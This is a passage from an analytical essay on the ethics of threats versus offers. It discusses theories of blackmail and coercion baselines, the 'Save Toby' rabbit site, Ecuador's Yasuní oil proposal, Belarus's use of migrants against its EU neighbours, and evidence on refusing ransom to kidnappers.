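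Berman's own theory is that the threat is evidence about the threatener. Telling Harry's wife would hurt Harry, so Ben should do it only if he has thought about it and believes it is justified. If he believed that she ought to know, he probably wouldn't sell his silence. His offer suggests that he doesn't believe this, so telling her would be wrong for him even if it would be right for a worried friend. Ben might instead think that Harry deserves to suffer, and that either exposure or a large payment would be enough punishment. Berman accepts this possibility but doubts that Ben would charge only as much as Harry deserved to pay, since Ben keeps the money.

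Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, doubts that a threat gets its wrongness from the act threatened. Picking someone's pocket is wrong, but a threat to do it is feeble, because the target can guard his wallet. A man who falsely says he is about to beat you up does you a more serious wrong than one who falsely warns you that somebody else will, although neither beating will happen. Anderson thinks the difference lies in the power a credible threatener has over his target. This is a good objection to the view that every wrongful threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong, but a court could still treat the threat as evidence of what Ben believed.

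That evidence can include the price. Berman imagines a neighbour who plans a wind turbine and will drop the plan for a sum equal to the energy savings she would lose. Her price gives no reason to doubt that she wants the turbine. If a newspaper would pay $1,000 for an embarrassing photograph of a celebrity, a photographer who offers it to the celebrity for the same price gives her a chance to buy it that she wouldn't otherwise have had. A high price is weaker evidence of a threat. If a couple want a baseball signed by Babe Ruth for their dying son, the owner of the last one available might demand $6,000, all the money they have. His demand is ruthless, but he is only threatening to keep his baseball.

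### A rabbit and an oilfield

Most of these theories of blackmail concern secrets. The "Save Toby" website and Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground are closer to moral trade, because the people asked to pay cared about an animal or a forest.

Toby's owner, who called himself James McEahly, wrote on the site, "I don't want to eat Toby, he is my friend." Memex's *Moral blackmail* reports that he claimed to have found Toby injured under a porch and nursed him back to health. Marginal Revolution's *Markets in bunny lives?* reported in March 2005 that he claimed to have received more than $18,000, and by early May he claimed more than $28,000. When PayPal refused to process further payments, he demanded that people buy 100,000 copies of his book instead.

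Snopes judged the site a hoax and recorded that on 9 February 2005 the site carried a note saying "this is a joke". The note later disappeared. The House Rabbit Society agrees that the site was probably a hoax and says that no rabbit appears to have died, though people evidently sent thousands of dollars. For anyone who believed the owner, this was still a threat, just as a robbery with an unloaded gun is still a robbery.

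Ecuador's offer was much larger and entirely public. In 2007 President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park. He asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion in return, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*. Americas Quarterly puts the revenue Ecuador would have given up at $7.2 billion, and the carbon dioxide kept out of the air at 400 million tons. Donors would have paid about $9 a ton, and would also have protected a very biodiverse forest and two of the world's last uncontacted tribes.

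The offer raised only $13 million in donations and $116 million in pledges. In August 2013 Correa cancelled it and opened the area to drilling. PBS (2013) quoted him as saying, "We weren't asking for charity." By then he valued the oil at $18 billion, and said drilling would spare 99 per cent of the park. Michigan Public (2013) summed up a critical view of the offer as "Pay us or we'll shoot the trees." Environmental groups promised to seek a referendum. Ecuador held one in August 2023, after years of drilling, and about 59 per cent of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground.

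### Rival baselines

To decide whether these were offers or threats, we need a baseline. In a 1969 article, Nozick argued that a proposal is a threat if it would make the target worse off than they would be in the expected course of events. He used "expected" to mean both what would normally happen and what morality requires. Where the two differ, he thought the moral standard usually takes precedence.

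In *Coercion*, Michael Garnett (2018) uses two cases from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer to show why many people prefer the moral standard. A private pharmacist charges a customer $50 for medicine he urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who must supply the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both customers must pay $50 or go without, but only the second pharmacist is withholding something she owes. Her demand would be coercive even if every public pharmacist in town took bribes and such demands were normal.

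Wertheimer therefore uses a moralised baseline, on which, roughly, one person coerces another only by proposing to violate the other's rights. Garnett notes that the rights may also be a third party's, as when a government harms migrants to put pressure on its neighbours.

The legal scholar Scott Altman added a third baseline, which is what the proposer would have done if he had been unable to make the proposal. This is very close to the default outcome in a moral trade. Berman objects with the case of a man who is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks up. If the law forbade him to sell it, he would happily give it away, but since he can sell it, he asks for $100. Altman counts this as coercion if the lawnmower is important enough to the collector. Most people would call it just a hard bargain, because the collector had no claim to a free lawnmower.

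Finally, we can ask how the target would have fared if the proposer had been absent altogether. Nozick's definition of an unproductive exchange includes this test, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to identify threats like Alice's.

These are the results for Toby and Yasuní:

| Test | Save Toby | Yasuní |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wasteful? | Yes, if it rewards people for getting rabbits to endanger | No, unless it leads governments to plan drilling they don't want |
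| Is it an unproductive exchange? | Yes, unless the owner wanted to eat Toby or had saved his life | No, if Ecuador wanted the oil revenue |
| Does it use someone else's leverage? | No | No, unless Ecuador was selling a claim that belonged to the tribes |
| Could the law forbid the act? (Feinberg) | Not on existing law about eating rabbits | Perhaps, if drilling would violate the tribes' rights |
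| Does the proposer seem to believe the act is justified? (Berman) | No, since he calls Toby his friend | Yes, since he wants money to fight poverty |
| Is the target worse off than normal? | Yes for a pet, no for a farmed rabbit | No, because governments usually extract their oil |
| Is the target worse off than morality requires? | Depends on whether people may eat rabbits | Depends on what Ecuador and the donors owed |
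| Is the target worse off than if the proposer couldn't ask for payment? | Yes, if he would have kept his friend | No, if Ecuador would have drilled |
| Is the target worse off than if the proposer were absent? | No, if he really saved Toby's life | Unclear |

Two of the tests for a threat favor Toby's owner. He used his own leverage, and he could lawfully have a butcher slaughter his rabbit. Sachs points out that federal and Californian extortion laws cover threats to other people's property but not to one's own. He thinks this gap could encourage people to buy Picassos and threaten to burn them. The website had imitators, including one who demanded a million euros to spare a rabbit called Bernd.

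What would normally happen to Toby depends on which rabbits we compare him with. In *SaveToby.com*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that people eat rabbits every day, and called the site "just the Coase Theorem in action". He meant that people who disliked the owner's plan could pay him not to carry it out. The economist Ronald Coase himself, however, endorsed Ginsburg and Shechtman's argument that blackmail wastes resources.

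The waste test could also have counted against Yasuní if the offer had succeeded. Pamela Martin, a political scientist, predicted in 2011 that other developing countries might copy it. Some might then have planned drilling just so they could be paid not to drill.

### When the parties disagree about what is owed

Wertheimer's baseline works for the pharmacists because everyone can agree that the public pharmacist owes her customers free medicine. People who make moral trades usually lack such agreement. Victoria may think Paul has a duty not to eat meat. In her view, he is like the corrupt pharmacist, charging her for what he should do anyway. Paul thinks he has no such duty and sees himself as the private pharmacist, asking a fair price for an inconvenience.

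A good trade counts as extortion if Victoria's values set the baseline. If the proposer's values set it instead, Alice's threat to the animals counts as an offer, because she doesn't think she owes them anything. In theory, using the correct moral view would solve the problem, but the parties disagree about what that view is. A treaty can settle the baseline, as one did for HFC-23, if the parties already agree on enough to sign it.

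Ecuador and its donors disagreed in a similar way. A donor might have thought that Ecuador already had a duty to protect the forest and the tribes, and that Correa was charging for something he owed. Ecuador described leaving the oil in the ground as a sacrifice for the whole world, and asked for money to create "a spirit of global co-responsibility", in the words of a trust-fund document published by the Convention on Biological Diversity. On that view, the donors failed to do their share.

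More recent work on coercion better explains what is objectionable about threats, but it doesn't resolve this disagreement. Stephen White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017), argues that a threatener shifts responsibility onto his target. Suppose Green tells Brown that she will beat him up if he comes to Malibu. Brown now has to keep Green from attacking him by choosing where he goes, although that should be Green's responsibility.

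White accepts that threatening a wrongful act is usually wrong, but denies that a threat is wrong only when the threatened act is. In his example, which resembles Toby's case, an author may destroy the only copy of his own manuscript, but he would wrong someone if he threatened to do so unless she went out with him.

Toby's owner likewise made strangers feel responsible for a rabbit that was his to look after. This convincingly explains what was wrong with the site, and it doesn't depend on whether people may eat rabbits. It helps less with Yasuní, because Ecuador openly asked other countries to take some responsibility for the forest. Whether that was unfair depends on whether those countries were already partly responsible, which was in dispute.

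Garnett thinks that Wertheimer's baseline is broadly right about when coercion is wrong, but that coercion can also harm people by subjecting them to someone else's will, even when it violates no one's rights. One of his examples is a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor. Toby's supporters were subject to his owner's will in a small way, even if they had no right to decide what the owner ate. Ecuador may have been more like the kidney seller than like a threatener. Correa described his choice as one between protecting the whole park and having money for the urgent needs of Ecuador's people. Even if this was bad for Ecuador, that doesn't settle whether anyone should have forbidden the offer.

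### Does the absent-proposer test escape the problem?

Asking how things would have gone without the proposer is an attractive test for people with different moral views, because they don't need to agree on what anyone owes. Bob can judge by his own values that he would be better off if Alice had never existed, and Alice can accept this as a fact about Bob even though she doesn't care about animals.

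But it gives a strange result for Toby if his owner's story is true. Without the owner, Toby would probably have died under the porch, since Snopes says that abandoned pet rabbits survive an average of three days outdoors. Killing him later would leave a rabbit lover no worse off than if the owner had never existed. The same reasoning would let anyone who rescues an animal demand money by threatening to kill it.

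The test is hard even to interpret in the case of Yasuní, because if Ecuador didn't exist, the oil would presumably belong to some other country, which might or might not have drilled for it.

Altman's baseline handles both cases better because it removes only the chance of payment, not the proposer. If we take Toby's owner at his word that Toby was his friend, he would have kept Toby if nobody could pay him. Ecuador would probably have drilled, as it did after the offer failed. A committed threatener would also have followed through, but drilling promised Ecuador billions of dollars, whereas carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. Only half the revenue was also a reasonable price for a government that wanted both the money and the forest.

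But even this default could change. In 2023 Ecuador's voters chose to leave the oil in the ground without the payment Correa had asked for. A donor in 2010 couldn't have known this, and might have spent a great deal on protection that voters later provided for free. Ord's doubts about what Paul would eat over the next ten years apply even more to a country that changes its government.

Drawing on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, Sachs offers a similar test based on the proposer's reasons. Suppose you plan to mow your lawn early on Sunday because you have errands in the afternoon. You can warn your neighbours and offer to mow later for a fee. If they turn out to like the noise, your plan still works. But if you chose the early hour because they would hate it and might pay you to stop, your plan would fail if they liked the noise.

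By this test, Toby's owner made a threat, because nobody would have paid him if nobody had minded Toby's death. Ecuador could have sold its oil even if nobody had cared about the forest.

Sachs proposes, partly in jest, a crime called "extortionate destruction". It would apply to people who threaten to destroy property, with wrongful intent to get someone else's property, when the destruction "would not substantially benefit the owner". The owner of a beloved old house could still offer to sell it cheaply to a preservation society instead of replacing it with flats, because he would profit from the flats. Toby's owner would have a harder time in court, because a rabbit stew is worth far less than $50,000.

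Another legal scholar, Lior Strahilevitz, objected that hunger strikers also threaten to destroy something valuable. Sachs replied in *Of Rabbits and Hunger Strikes* that hunger strikers seldom want money and that a person's body isn't property in the ordinary sense. Strahilevitz also objected that if an owner threatened to burn a painting, the state could buy it by compulsory purchase. Sachs replied that the owner could demand secrecy along with the money, so the state might not hear of the threat in time.

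Any test of what benefits the proposer still requires some moral judgement. Ginsburg and Shechtman exclude the pleasure of hurting people and the value of a reputation for carrying out threats. Without the second exclusion, a threatener who wanted to be believed next time could say that killing the rabbit benefited him. People with very different values could probably accept both exclusions, since any of them might be the next target. They would have to agree on far more to decide whether Paul owes it to animals not to eat them.

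It is harder to find out what the proposer really wants. McEahly made this easy by announcing that he didn't want to eat Toby, but a more careful owner would have claimed to love rabbit stew.

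## Migrants sent to a border to extract concessions

Toby's owner had leverage only over people who cared about a rabbit. A government that sends migrants to a neighbour's border has leverage because the neighbour doesn't want to let them in but has committed itself, in law and in public, to not leaving people in danger. Belarus used this tactic against Poland, Lithuania and Latvia in 2021.

### What happened on the Belarusian border

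In mid-2021 President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Belarus would no longer stop refugees from travelling west. The German newspaper taz reports in *Urteil zu Pushbacks* that he wanted to retaliate for EU economic sanctions. His government gave tourist visas to people who would not otherwise have gone there, and his security forces took them to the border. Aleksandra Ancite-Jepifánova (2026) adds in *Migration Blackmail and Instrumentalisation as Justifications for Deterrence and Exclusion* that the state arranged direct flights to Minsk and worked with travel agencies in the Middle East.

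Lukashenko denies using migrants for political pressure, so we have to infer what he wanted. In *Can States Resist Migration Blackmail While Protecting Migrants?* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Sharp thinks Lukashenko probably hoped both to get the sanctions lifted and to destabilise the EU. If he wanted the sanctions lifted, sending the migrants was a moral threat, and a concession might have ended it. If he mainly wanted revenge or disorder, sending them already gave him that, and no concession would reliably have stopped him.

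The EU imposed more sanctions instead of lifting the existing ones. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia changed their laws so that guards could force people back into Belarus without considering their asylum claims, as Verfassungsblog's *From the EU-Belarus Border to Strasbourg* explains. In the autumn, several airlines stopped carrying Iraqis, Syrians and Yemenis to Minsk under pressure from the EU, and crossings fell considerably.

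Belarus often refused to take back the people its neighbours returned. Some camped on the border for weeks until Belarus let them in and deported them. Thirty-two Afghans were stuck in a makeshift camp on the Polish border from 8 August to 23 October, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber hearings concerning Latvia, Lithuania and Poland* (2025). A refugee whom Sharp quotes described Belarusian police beating people, taking their money and sending them back to Poland, "and so on and on between Poland and Belarus." Migrants have also accused the Polish side of beating them, setting dogs on them and giving them water laced with pepper spray. By February 2025, activists had documented 88 deaths on the Polish border alone.

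It is less clear whether Belarus is still doing this deliberately. Ancite-Jepifánova interviewed more than 40 migrants and about 20 lawyers and aid volunteers. She found that since 2022 most people have come through Russia, usually with the help of smugglers, and she sees no clear evidence of a central policy to send them. The Polish government disagrees. It claims that Belarusian officers have joined attacks on Polish patrols and supervised the digging of tunnels under the border fence, according to Radio Zachód's *Przedłużono czasowe zawieszenie prawa do azylu na granicy z Białorusią* (2026). Some of this could happen without orders from Minsk, since Ancite-Jepifánova also found corruption among low-level officials.

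In March 2025 Poland stopped accepting most asylum applications at its border with Belarus. By 16 August 2026 it had refused to accept applications from 492 people and had accepted them from 178 in vulnerable groups, such as pregnant women and unaccompanied children. It has repeatedly renewed the measure and is urging the EU to allow similar suspensions elsewhere, as Ciobanu reports in *Poland halted asylum claims at the Belarus border and now wants Europe* (2026).

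Fakti.bg's *Poland extends buffer zone along border with Belarus* (2026) reports that crossing attempts have since fallen to 482 from January to 24 November 2026, compared with nearly 29,400 in the same period of 2025. The asylum suspension is unlikely to be the main reason, because it was already in force for most of the 2025 period. Poland has also spent nearly 3 billion zlotys (about $740 million) on a second line of fencing, watchtowers and drone detection. The Polish interior ministry says that activity is moving to the Lithuanian and Latvian borders, so some of Poland's improvement may have come from shifting the problem to its neighbours.

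### The court's ruling

On 24 November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights decided three cases about events in 2021 and 2022. It found that Belarus had used migrants to destabilise its neighbours. ABC Color's *TEDH* (2026) reports that the court called this practice inherently exploitative because it treats people as instruments.

The court nevertheless gave the neighbours more freedom to turn people away. They may close their borders completely and return people to Belarus without checking whether Belarus would give them a proper asylum hearing. But guards must first identify anyone who is obviously vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person, and anyone who faces a real and immediate danger of death or ill-treatment. Migrants have to prove such a danger themselves, unless they have a good reason for being unable to, such as being stuck between two borders.

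Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026) reports the court's rulings. Latvia broke the ban on inhuman treatment by returning children and the relatives with them, but not by returning other adults. Poland broke it by expelling one Afghan despite an interim order from the court. The judges found, by 11 votes to 6, that Lithuania had not broken the ban by returning four Cubans. They also found that Lithuania had detained the four unlawfully, and ordered it to pay each €15,000.

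### Why humane commitments give a threatener leverage

The political scientist Kelly Greenhill, whose *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010) studies how governments use migrants to coerce others, argues that liberal democracies are especially vulnerable to this tactic. According to Global-e, they incur what she calls a hypocrisy cost when they restrict migration in ways that clash with their human-rights commitments. Tufts Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026) says that coercion succeeds in her cases when the coercer exploits existing divisions in the target country.

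One of those cases shows that hypocrisy can't be the whole explanation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, China supported North Korea partly because it feared that a collapse would send refugees across the border. China isn't a liberal democracy, yet the prospect of a large influx was enough to give North Korea leverage. Activists did add the kind of pressure Greenhill describes, though, by filming asylum seekers' attempts to escape.

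Any count of such cases also depends on disputed judgements about what governments intended. Belarus in 2021 would appear on almost any list, but if Ancite-Jepifánova is right, Belarus since 2022 has merely failed to stop people from leaving. Success is hard to judge too. Lukashenko didn't get the sanctions lifted, but he may have been satisfied with the disorder. If a government quietly makes concessions to avoid a threatened influx, the public may never hear of it, so the known cases may not be typical.

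A simple calculation shows how the two sources of leverage fit together. Suppose that a government expects some cost, in money and votes, from admitting a group of migrants, and some other cost, in conscience, reputation and court judgments, from turning them away. If it must do one or the other, it will choose whichever costs less, so that is also the most it would pay to avoid the choice. The numbers here are invented:

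| Government | Cost of admitting them | Cost of turning them away | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant but humane | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Hardened | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Welcoming | 5 | 100 | 5 |

A government can therefore make itself harder to threaten by caring less about the people at its border. But those people suffer just as much when it turns them away, and it now has less reason to avoid doing so. If it wanted to resist threats to protect such people, caring less about them works against that goal. The government that welcomes the migrants is even harder to threaten, and none of them have to stay in the forest.

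Some governments may not mind being threatened. *Migration Blackmail in Practice* (Woollard, 2026) calls European states "willing victims" because they have used these crises to justify asylum restrictions they already wanted. Such a government is even less exposed than the hardened one, since the threat gives it an excuse to turn people away.

### Who is responsible for the harm

Bazargan's theory of moral coercion helps to explain what a threatener does to a target who cares about other people. As in the example of the fifty hostages, the wrongdoer makes the target choose between two harms to others, so that she will commit, enable or allow the lesser one. The wrongdoer doesn't have to make a demand. In one of Bazargan's examples, a villain throws a bomb towards thirty children in an alley, expecting a passer-by to grab it and throw it in the only other possible direction, towards the person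 the villain wants to kill. Using human shields works in a similar way. So does leaving migrants in a forest and refusing to take them back, because the neighbouring country then has to decide what to do even if nobody has made a demand.

Bazargan thinks the villain is more responsible for the death than the passer-by. But the passer-by is no less responsible than she would be if the bomb had rolled off a roof by accident. Her responsibility is limited because she had few options, whether or not a villain took the others away. The victim's family should seek compensation from the villain first. If they can't reach the villain, they may have a claim against the passer-by, even if she was right to throw the bomb.

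Poland has a weaker excuse than the passer-by, who couldn't save everyone. Poland could have let the migrants in by accepting some burden. Sharp says a border guard who forces people back is like someone who blocks a door through which a victim could escape a torturer. He concludes that Poland shares responsibility with Belarus for the harm that follows.

Compensation has roughly followed the order Bazargan's theory would suggest when the main wrongdoer is out of reach. Belarus isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the four Cubans couldn't sue it in Strasbourg, but they could sue Lithuania. But the award was for Lithuania's own wrong in detaining them, not for harm that Belarus had forced on it. Lithuania is separately claiming more than €200 million from Belarus at the International Court of Justice.

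Bazargan also explains why giving in to such pressure can feel like letting evil succeed. The passer-by doesn't intend anyone's death, which would normally make her act less bad than a deliberate killing. But the villain intends the death and causes it through her, so Bazargan thinks she should give it as much weight as a deliberate killing when she decides what to do. She may also give some weight to not being used. If the two harms are close enough in size, this can permit her to refuse.

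This matters most when the concession would harm other people. In 2020 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced that Türkiye would no longer stop migrants from crossing into Europe. Sharp thinks Erdoğan wanted more money and EU support for Turkish military operations in northern Syria. Paying money would mainly have cost the EU. Supporting the operations would have made the EU a party to what happened to people in Syria, and Sharp thinks this would have been wrong.

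Someone with an absolute rule against harming innocent people is harder to manipulate. If she will never kill one person to save fifty, a villain who knows this has no reason to take fifty hostages to make her do it. Bazargan notes an exception. If she aims to break her rule as few times as possible over her life, a villain could threaten to force her to break it ten times later unless she breaks it once now. Even the strictest rule doesn't protect the hostages from a villain who doesn't know about it. At a border, a government that would never return anyone to danger can't be frightened into doing so, but a hostile neighbour can still make it bear the burden of admitting people.

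### Sharp's case for letting people in

Sharp defines migration blackmail as a threat involving migration that one state makes to extract unrelated concessions from another. The definition covers what both Belarus and Türkiye did, but the two cases differ under the default test. Belarus brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Türkiye had been holding migrants back under a 2016 agreement with the EU and threatened to stop doing so, much as the Chinese factories warned they would switch off their incinerators. Ancite-Jepifánova points out that human-rights law doesn't require a country to stop people from crossing its borders irregularly.

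Sharp argues that migrants' interests in finding protection and avoiding harm should come before a state's interest in avoiding blackmail. His main reason is that closing the border usually harms migrants rather than merely failing to help them. A parent's special duties to his own children don't permit him to hurt other people's children. Similarly, a government's duties to its citizens don't permit it to force migrants back into danger.

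Sharp thinks the target state would have a duty of rescue even if closing the border were only a failure to help. Suppose Jim starts throwing babies into a pool and Tina is the only capable swimmer nearby. She can rightly complain about Jim, but she still has to save the babies. Sharp adds that target states often helped create the problem, by contributing to wars that displaced people, paying neighbours to hold migrants back or opposing plans to share refugees. His argument doesn't depend on this, and he accepts that Finland, for example, may bear little blame for similar pressure from Russia.

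Sharp therefore wants target states to open their borders enough for people to apply for asylum, and to deport those whose claims fail after a fair hearing. The obvious objection is that this will encourage more blackmail, which is also a common reason for refusing to pay ransom for hostages. Sharp replies that the EU could admit the migrants without conceding anything to Lukashenko, by keeping its sanctions. A country that showed it could cope with the arrivals would also give him less reason to send more.

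This reply is convincing if the target loses little by admitting people, like the welcoming government in the table. If the loss is 40, a hostile neighbour can keep imposing it, and one that wants disorder may be glad to. More migrants may also come once people learn that the route is open. Sharp argues that a few thousand more refugees wouldn't seriously burden a target country's citizens. Polish guards recorded far more crossing attempts than that in 2025, though people often try several times. However, Ancite-Jepifánova notes that far fewer people arrived from Belarus than across the Mediterranean, and that the EU has taken in several million Ukrainians. These figures suggest that the burden so far is bearable, but they are weaker evidence about a route that stays open permanently.

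Hallvard Sandven (2026), in *Migration Blackmail and the Reasonable Policymaker*, raises a political difficulty. The burden of admitting migrants comes mostly from voters' hostility to them. Voters could change their minds, but a minister can't wait for that. If she lets people in, voters may replace her with someone who treats migrants worse. Sandven points out that the countries where Sharp's policies would be politically easy are the ones that nobody could blackmail this way. Sharp's advice is therefore hardest to follow where it is most needed, though this doesn't show that closing the border is right.

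Woollard complains that Sharp doesn't explain which moral framework he uses, or how the blackmailer's wrongdoing affects the target's duties. The example of Tina and the pool answers the second point. Woollard also argues that most of the migrants choose to take part because their alternatives are worse, and that travelling with a state's help may be safer than paying smugglers. If so, the blackmailer may do them less harm than Sharp assumes, but that doesn't give the target any more right to force them back.

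Maciej Grześkowiak (2026), in *Agency, Rights, and Security in 'Migration Blackmail'*, thinks that Sharp underestimates the danger that Russia or Belarus might send agents among the migrants. But he sees this as a reason to let people in and check them. Guards who immediately force someone back learn nothing about who he is, and he may get through unnoticed next time. Grześkowiak also objects to weighing interests when someone faces torture, because the legal ban on returning people to torture is absolute. The November ruling kept that ban but reduced how much guards must do to identify the people it protects.

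### Reducing the leverage without hurting the migrants

The ruling makes it legally easier to turn most adults away, so it reduces a hostile neighbour's leverage, as hardening does. But it also gives a government that wants to put pressure on its neighbours a reason to recruit families, because guards can't lawfully send back young children and the relatives looking after them. Removing this exception would take away that reason, but only by letting guards return the children.

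Stopping flights kept people from becoming stranded in the forest, and it probably did more than the border guards to reduce crossings in late 2021. But the airlines refused passengers by nationality, so they also stopped Syrians and Yemenis who were fleeing persecution and had no better route. Sharp would add safe routes that bypass the blackmailer, so that someone with a good asylum claim could travel directly to the EU without needing a Belarusian visa.

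Sanctions on officials can penalize the threatener without affecting the migrants. They may not work on Belarus, because Lukashenko was retaliating against earlier sanctions, and further ones didn't make him take people back. Sharing arrivals among many countries would reduce the burden on each, but governments have to agree to it. Poland has opposed a strong sharing scheme, and Європейська правда's *ЄСПЛ визнав порушення прав людини двома країнами ЄС у справі про міграцію* (2026) reports that Lithuania plans to pay next year instead of taking anyone.

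European governments could also rely less on their neighbours to hold migrants back. Woollard observes that the leaders most willing to accept money for this are often unscrupulous, and so more likely to demand something else later. Ending such deals would remove those leaders' leverage, but more people would then reach Europe, and governments would have to be ready to receive them.

Sharp also allows for pressure that makes rich countries do their share. In Bazargan's theory, using someone's moral aims against her doesn't wrong her if it only makes her do what she already had a duty to do. Countries that shelter many refugees could reasonably press richer ones for help on that basis. Kenya has raised about $300 million through tactics that included threatening to close the Dadaab refugee camp and expel the people in it. Even if the donors owed Kenya that money, the refugees had done nothing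 to deserve the threat.

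## Refusing to pay ransom for hostages

Refusing every demand is the simplest defence against threats. Governments that refuse to pay ransom usually argue that giving in would encourage more threats, the same reason given by governments that turn back migrants sent to their borders. Researchers have tested this claim on several decades of kidnappings and compared what happens to hostages whose governments pay and hostages whose governments refuse.

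### One refusal and a policy of refusing

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which the economist Daniel Ellsberg first gave as a lecture in 1959, analyses whether the target of a threat should comply or resist, given that the threatener may or may not punish resistance. Ellsberg argues that the target should comply if the chance of punishment is greater than the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. This critical risk was one half for Bob. If the target loses 20 by complying and 100 if punished, it is 20 per cent, so the target should sometimes comply even though the threatener is probably bluffing.

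Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind himself (as Schelling described), put up a forfeit, make the target unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. The threat can work even if the target has some doubt. In this example, the threatener only has to convince the target that there is more than a one-in-five chance he will carry it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar point, that extortion works best when the target has little to gain and much to lose by not giving in.

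Suppose that kidnappers carry out half of their threats when a target refuses to pay. The target then loses 50 on average each time it refuses, so paying a ransom of 20 is better in any single case. But a target with a reputation for paying may attract more kidnappers. If it faces ten threats a year and always pays, it loses 200. If a reputation for refusing cuts the number of threats to three, the target loses only 150, even though paying would have saved it 30 each time. If the number falls only to five, the target loses 250 and would have done better by always paying.

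The break-even point is the critical risk divided by the chance that kidnappers will carry out a threat after a refusal. Here it is 40 per cent, so a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if it cuts the number of threats by more than 60 per cent.

### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorists since March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who shot Robert Kennedy. President Nixon said at a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation research institute explains that Nixon's answer became general policy without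 a review of the alternatives. Officials later defended it as a deterrent.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, provide the best statistical support for this defence. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Canada. They modelled kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate, and looked for dates when that rate changed. They estimate that terrorists' successes in winning concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the figure was 26 to 57 per cent. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, cite an earlier estimate that each concession leads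 to two or three more abductions.

These results are not fully independent, because eight of the ten paying countries also belong to the European group. The groups also behaved more alike than their labels suggest. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8 per cent for the ten paying countries. Between 1978 and 2000, the figures were 23.1 per cent for Americans and 20.2 per cent for the paying countries. Some of the concessions in cases involving Americans probably came from other governments trying to free them, and some from secret American deals.

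Jenkins found little sign of deterrence in the raw numbers. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans, so the two countries with the firmest policies against paying had the most kidnappings. Nor did kidnappings of Americans noticeably decline after 1973, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. But there may be more Americans in dangerous places, and kidnappers might have taken even more of them without the policy. The average of only about eight cases a year makes it hard to tell whether the policy deters kidnappers.

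According to Jenkins, a policy of refusing to pay may fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know about it, don't believe it or don't care. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 American kidnappings, and a gang will take money from a hostage's family or employer. When Argentina's government refused to bargain in the early 1970s, guerrillas started kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Other kidnappers want publicity, protection from bombing or an excuse to kill someone, and they can get these whether or not anyone pays.

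Kidnappers may also not know whom they are taking. Jenkins describes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadist groups often seize whoever is available, whatever their nationality. If kidnappers can't tell an American from a Frenchman until they have caught him, an American refusal to pay makes it slightly less profitable to kidnap any Westerner. Many countries share the benefit, but the hostages harmed by the refusal are American, so each government would do best to pay quietly for its own citizens and let the others refuse.

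### What happens to the hostages

Nationality matters much more after the kidnapping. In the West Point data, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a think tank study of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001, found that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of British hostages and 25 per cent of Americans.

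The captors' hostility explains some of this difference. The United States and Britain were fighting jihadist groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, and revenge was one of the groups' aims. Britain also refuses to pay other kinds of kidnappers, but those kidnappers killed only 6 per cent of their British hostages. Jenkins suggests that private payers met the kidnappers' demands in some of these cases.

It helps to compare hostages held by the same group. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity. Even this comparison is imperfect, because ISIS had a particular reason to kill Americans once the United States started bombing it. But France had a similarly bad reputation among jihadists, and they still released French hostages much more often than American ones.

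After a failed attempt in 2010 to rescue an aid worker, Michel Germaneau, France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages who died in the period New America studied, 12 died after that raid. But one in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage, so it is unclear how many of these people died because their government wouldn't pay.

We can roughly compare the kidnappings that refusal prevents with the deaths it might cause. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people from a country that refuses to pay. By Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, they would have taken 187 if it had paid. If policy entirely explained the difference in death rates among jihadists' hostages, 47 of the 100 would die under refusal, and about 22 of the 187, or 12 per cent, would die under payment. Refusal would save hostages' lives only if it raised the death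 rate from 12 per cent to less than about 22 per cent. Most of the gap between 12 and 47 per cent would then have to come from something unrelated to ransom, such as hostility to Americans.

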